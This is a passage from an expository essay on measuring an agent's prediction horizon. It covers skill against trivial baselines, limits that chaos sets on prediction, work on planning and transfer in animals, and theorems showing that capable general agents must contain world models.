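The best baseline may change with distance. On the road, an agent that always predicts no change with 100% confidence has an average Brier score of $1 - p_h$. From the seventh step on, this is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. At each distance, the tester should use whichever trivial predictor scores best.

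Suppose a traffic reporter hears about every switch five steps before it happens. The reporter knows the next five states and assumes that the last of them will continue. If the tester marks yes-or-no answers, the results are:

| Steps ahead | "Same as now" | Reporter | Reporter's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 80% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 67% | 80% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 56% | 60% | 0.10 |
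| 30 | 52% | 54% | 0.03 |

The reporter's skill never quite reaches zero, so the tester has to choose a threshold. The horizon is 8 steps if skill must be at least 0.5, and 19 steps if 0.1 is enough. Using statistical significance as the threshold would be a mistake, because a tester who asked more questions would find a longer horizon for the same reporter. At 30 steps, for example, the reporter's lead is about 1.5 percentage points, which would take roughly 4,000 independent questions to distinguish from luck.

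A curve can also fall and rise again. Someone who knows only that a market blocks the road every Saturday can predict next Saturday better than next Tuesday. The tester should therefore publish the whole curve along with the horizon.

### Limits set by chaos

No agent, however intelligent, could beat a prediction of "the same as now" on the road without some warning of a change. Chaotic systems limit prediction in a different way, even if nothing in them is random. Two almost identical starting points lead to very different results, and no agent can measure the starting point exactly.

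The *Lyapunov time* of a system, $T$, is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.72. An initial error $\varepsilon_0$ therefore reaches the largest error that the tester will tolerate, $\varepsilon$, after

$$t = T \ln \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_0}$$

Suppose $T$ is two days, the agent's measurements are off by 0.1%, and the tester tolerates an error of 10%. Even with a perfect model, the agent's horizon is 2 × ln 100, or about 9 days. Instruments ten times as precise would add less than 5 days. Intelligence can help an agent build a better model and get closer to this limit, but it can't slow the growth of errors.

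The real limit is often uncertain. Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks, partly because small-scale errors grow very quickly. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges this estimate. The researchers used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions for past periods, and the resulting forecasts were skilful for at least 33 days. This shows that good enough starting conditions exist, but the researchers found them using the weather that followed, which forecasters don't have in advance.

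The AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that tiny errors grew much too slowly in one of them. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines whether such behaviour is a useful property or a defect of accurate AI weather models.

Chaos makes it misleading to compare prediction horizons in days or years. Like the weather, the solar system is chaotic, but astronomers can predict the planets' orbits for millions of years. An astronomer's horizon may be hundreds of millions of times longer than a weather forecaster's, but this difference is almost no evidence that the astronomer is more intelligent.

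Measuring horizons in Lyapunov times is fairer. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) does this for 135 chaotic systems. It puts the usual limit of useful prediction at 3 to 5 Lyapunov times, which by the formula above corresponds to initial errors of about 5% to 0.7% of the largest tolerable error. On average, the paper's method stayed within a fairly tight error limit for more than one Lyapunov time, longer than any method it was compared with.

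Sharper senses still give an agent an advantage, because measurements ten times as precise extend its predictions by 2.3 Lyapunov times in any chaotic system. The tester should therefore give all agents the same measurements where possible. Alternatively, the tester can divide an agent's skill at each distance by that of the best known predictor, which also works for random systems like the road. If the best weather model has a skill of 0.4 a week ahead and the agent has 0.3, the agent achieves three quarters of the best skill shown so far. This ratio can't be used at distances where the best predictor has no skill.

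### Planning and transfer

Poth and colleagues argue that animals need to predict far ahead to plan. A tick doesn't need to do much of this. It waits on a plant until it smells a chemical that mammals give off, then lets go and usually lands on one. An animal choosing between routes needs predictions that are detached from what it senses now and reach further in space and time. Poth and colleagues call this *spatiotemporal depth*.

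When a rat is first put in a Y-shaped maze, it runs down both arms to look for the reward. Later it pauses at the fork, and cells in its hippocampus become active as if it were running. It appears to be trying out the routes in its head, which takes less energy than running them. To choose between them, it has to predict what it would find if it went left and what it would find if it went right. A tester who wants to know whether an agent can plan should therefore ask it to predict the distant results of different actions, as well as what will happen whatever it does.

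Poth and colleagues think that, besides depth, an agent needs to transfer accurate predictions to new contexts and fill in the details there, which they call *re-concretisation*. Northwestern crows, for example, hide food among rocks, in clumps of grass and on river banks. *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, adds that the agent may also need to reinterpret its goal. When food is plentiful in summer, a crow has less reason to hide it from thieves, but it may still need a store for the winter. As a failure of transfer, Poth and colleagues cite an image classifier that seemed to recognise animals but had learned to recognise blurred backgrounds, which are common in close-up photographs.

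The division of accuracy into trueness (being on target) and precision (being narrow) helps explain what happens to predictions at long range. A forecaster might predict 21 ± 1 °C for tomorrow and 20 ± 6 °C for the same day next month. The second forecast may be equally true, but it is much less precise, and anyone could get it from past records. The forecaster's horizon is how far ahead they can predict before an honest forecast becomes no better than those records.

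Overly precise forecasts don't extend how far ahead an agent's predictions hold, because they score worse. If next month's temperatures vary around 20 °C with a standard deviation of 6 °C, a bell-shaped forecast with the same mean and spread gets an average logarithmic score of about −3.2. Narrowing the forecast's standard deviation to 1 °C lowers the score to about −18.9.

Poth and colleagues conclude that biological intelligence is a relation between an agent and its environment. Because the same predictions may be excellent in one environment and useless in another, they see little sense in judging an agent's internal model by itself. This view is reasonable for explaining how an animal survives, but less helpful for comparing animals, because each could be perfectly suited to its own surroundings. Poth and colleagues also suspect that deep, accurate prediction becomes easier as an environment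 becomes narrower, so a specialist could have a very long prediction horizon in a very narrow environment. A tester has to measure horizons in several environments, including new ones, to notice this.

Their contrast between animals and AI is weaker. They describe AI systems as producing an output for each input and then doing nothing, whereas animals constantly act and respond to feedback. That description doesn't fit programs such as DreamerV3, which learn by acting and observing the results. Such a program may still transfer its knowledge worse than a crow, but that would have to be tested.

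### What success at long-range goals requires

The animal examples suggest that planning needs good predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

They assume a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state, and a world model has to capture these probabilities. The agent receives a goal and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

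A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its *depth*, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to complete a series of repairs or else find an engineer. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The proof shows how to work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. The tester gives it a choice between two bets on its next ten pushes. If it starts by turning left, it succeeds if the door opens at most $r$ times. If it starts by turning right, it succeeds if the door opens more than $r$ times. Its chances are:

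| $r$ | At most $r$ openings (left) | More than $r$ openings (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |

A perfect agent turns right when $r$ is 6 and left when $r$ is 7. It would switch at that point only if the door opened between about 65% and 74% of the time. If the tester asks about 100 pushes instead, the agent switches at 70, which narrows the range to 69.4% to 70.4%. The tester can measure what the agent's choices imply about the door without asking it for a prediction.

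An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. If $\delta$ is 0.1, it can choose the worse bet only when that bet is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one. When $r$ is 6, the worse bet is 54% as likely to succeed, so the agent has to turn right.

If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate from the agent's choices, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

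For the door, where $P$ is 0.7, the largest possible errors in percentage points are:

| Goal depth $n$ | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 15 | 46 |
| 201 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 2,001 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent must have an accurate model if it maintains that level on deep enough goals. But it can still be ignorant of rare events. For an event that happens 0.1% of the time, the bound on the model's error at a depth of 201 with $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the event's probability.

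An agent that looks only one step ahead may have an excellent world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed. Suppose one button opens a door 70% of the time and another opens it 40% of the time. An agent that wants the door open immediately only needs to know that the first button is better. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 99% and 1%, so its choice puts no useful limit on either probability. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds generally for agents whose goals all concern the immediate result of their first action.

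They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

### Replies and extensions

The theorem concerns information in an agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses a world model to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier companion theorem leaves open how, or whether, the model is represented inside the agent. This matters little for a measure based on behaviour.

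A more serious objection is that no realistic agent meets the condition on failures. If an agent is 99% as likely as a perfect one to achieve each of a series of independent sub-goals, it is 37% as likely to achieve 100 in a row and less than 1% as likely to achieve 500. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any imperfect agent that responds only to its goal and the current state will eventually exceed any fixed limit on $\delta$ short of complete failure.

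They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. At a depth of 100, their guarantee limits the error to 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the earlier theorem. In a maze with 625 squares, an agent reliably found a key and a door at certified transitions, but often went round in circles looking for a pen and paper at uncertified ones. To certify a transition, however, the tester must know its true probability or have a good estimate, which is practical in a simulator but rarely in a natural environment such as a forest.

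Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the agent does well on average over a set of test goals, and allows it to choose at random. Nayebi also considers agents that can't see everything. Such an agent's observations may fit several hidden states, so its choices no longer reveal the probabilities directly. But to do well, it has to remember enough to distinguish between pasts that lead to clearly different futures, provided the goals test that difference. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) goes further by considering agents that aren't told which task they face and have to work it out from experience.

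*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see everything, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. The result is odd because a robot with no sensors could wander at random until it had pushed the door ten times, without ever noticing the door. Its only intelligent decision would be its initial choice between the bets. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

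Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between having the door open on every push in one series and having it stay shut on every push in another. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) narrows the claim. An agent that does well on deep goals must have an accurate model of the actions it can use, but not necessarily of anything else.

These theorems strengthen the case for measuring prediction, because they show that an agent can't be good at achieving many different long-term goals without information that would allow accurate predictions. They don't show that this information is enough, since an agent with a perfect world model may still plan badly or have no interest in the goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate an agent that knows a lot but plans badly.

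### Slow and repetitive processes

A long horizon may only mean that the environment changes slowly. A, the lamp-watcher, would be just as accurate a year ahead as a minute ahead, but its skill is zero at every distance.

Slow change can also make an agent seem better at predicting far ahead. If the road had a 0.05% chance of switching at each step instead of 5%, an agent that always predicted "the same as now" would be right 68% of the time after 1,000 steps, about as often as after ten steps on the original road. It would seem to predict a hundred times further ahead without having learned anything. If "the same as now" is the baseline, the agent's skill is zero on both roads.

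That baseline is too weak for processes that repeat. The time of sunrise six months from now is very different from today's, so anyone with an old almanac would appear to predict far ahead. A better baseline is the sunrise time on the same date last year.

*Context parroting* (2025) applies this idea to chaotic systems. Its baseline finds an earlier stretch of the record that resembles the latest one and copies what came next. The baseline predicted better than several large pretrained forecasting models. One of those models, Chronos, did extremely well in one example by copying in a similar way, while the others tended to drift towards the average. Comparing the models only with an average would not have shown how little some of them added to simple copying.

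An agent can also make its long-range predictions come true by keeping its surroundings stable. A thermostat set to 20 °C, for example, in effect correctly predicts the room's temperature next January. It seems to predict very well far ahead when compared with a baseline from unheated rooms. The tester should instead calculate the baseline from the room the thermostat controls. Always predicting 20 °C is then just as accurate, so the thermostat's skill is zero however far ahead it predicts.
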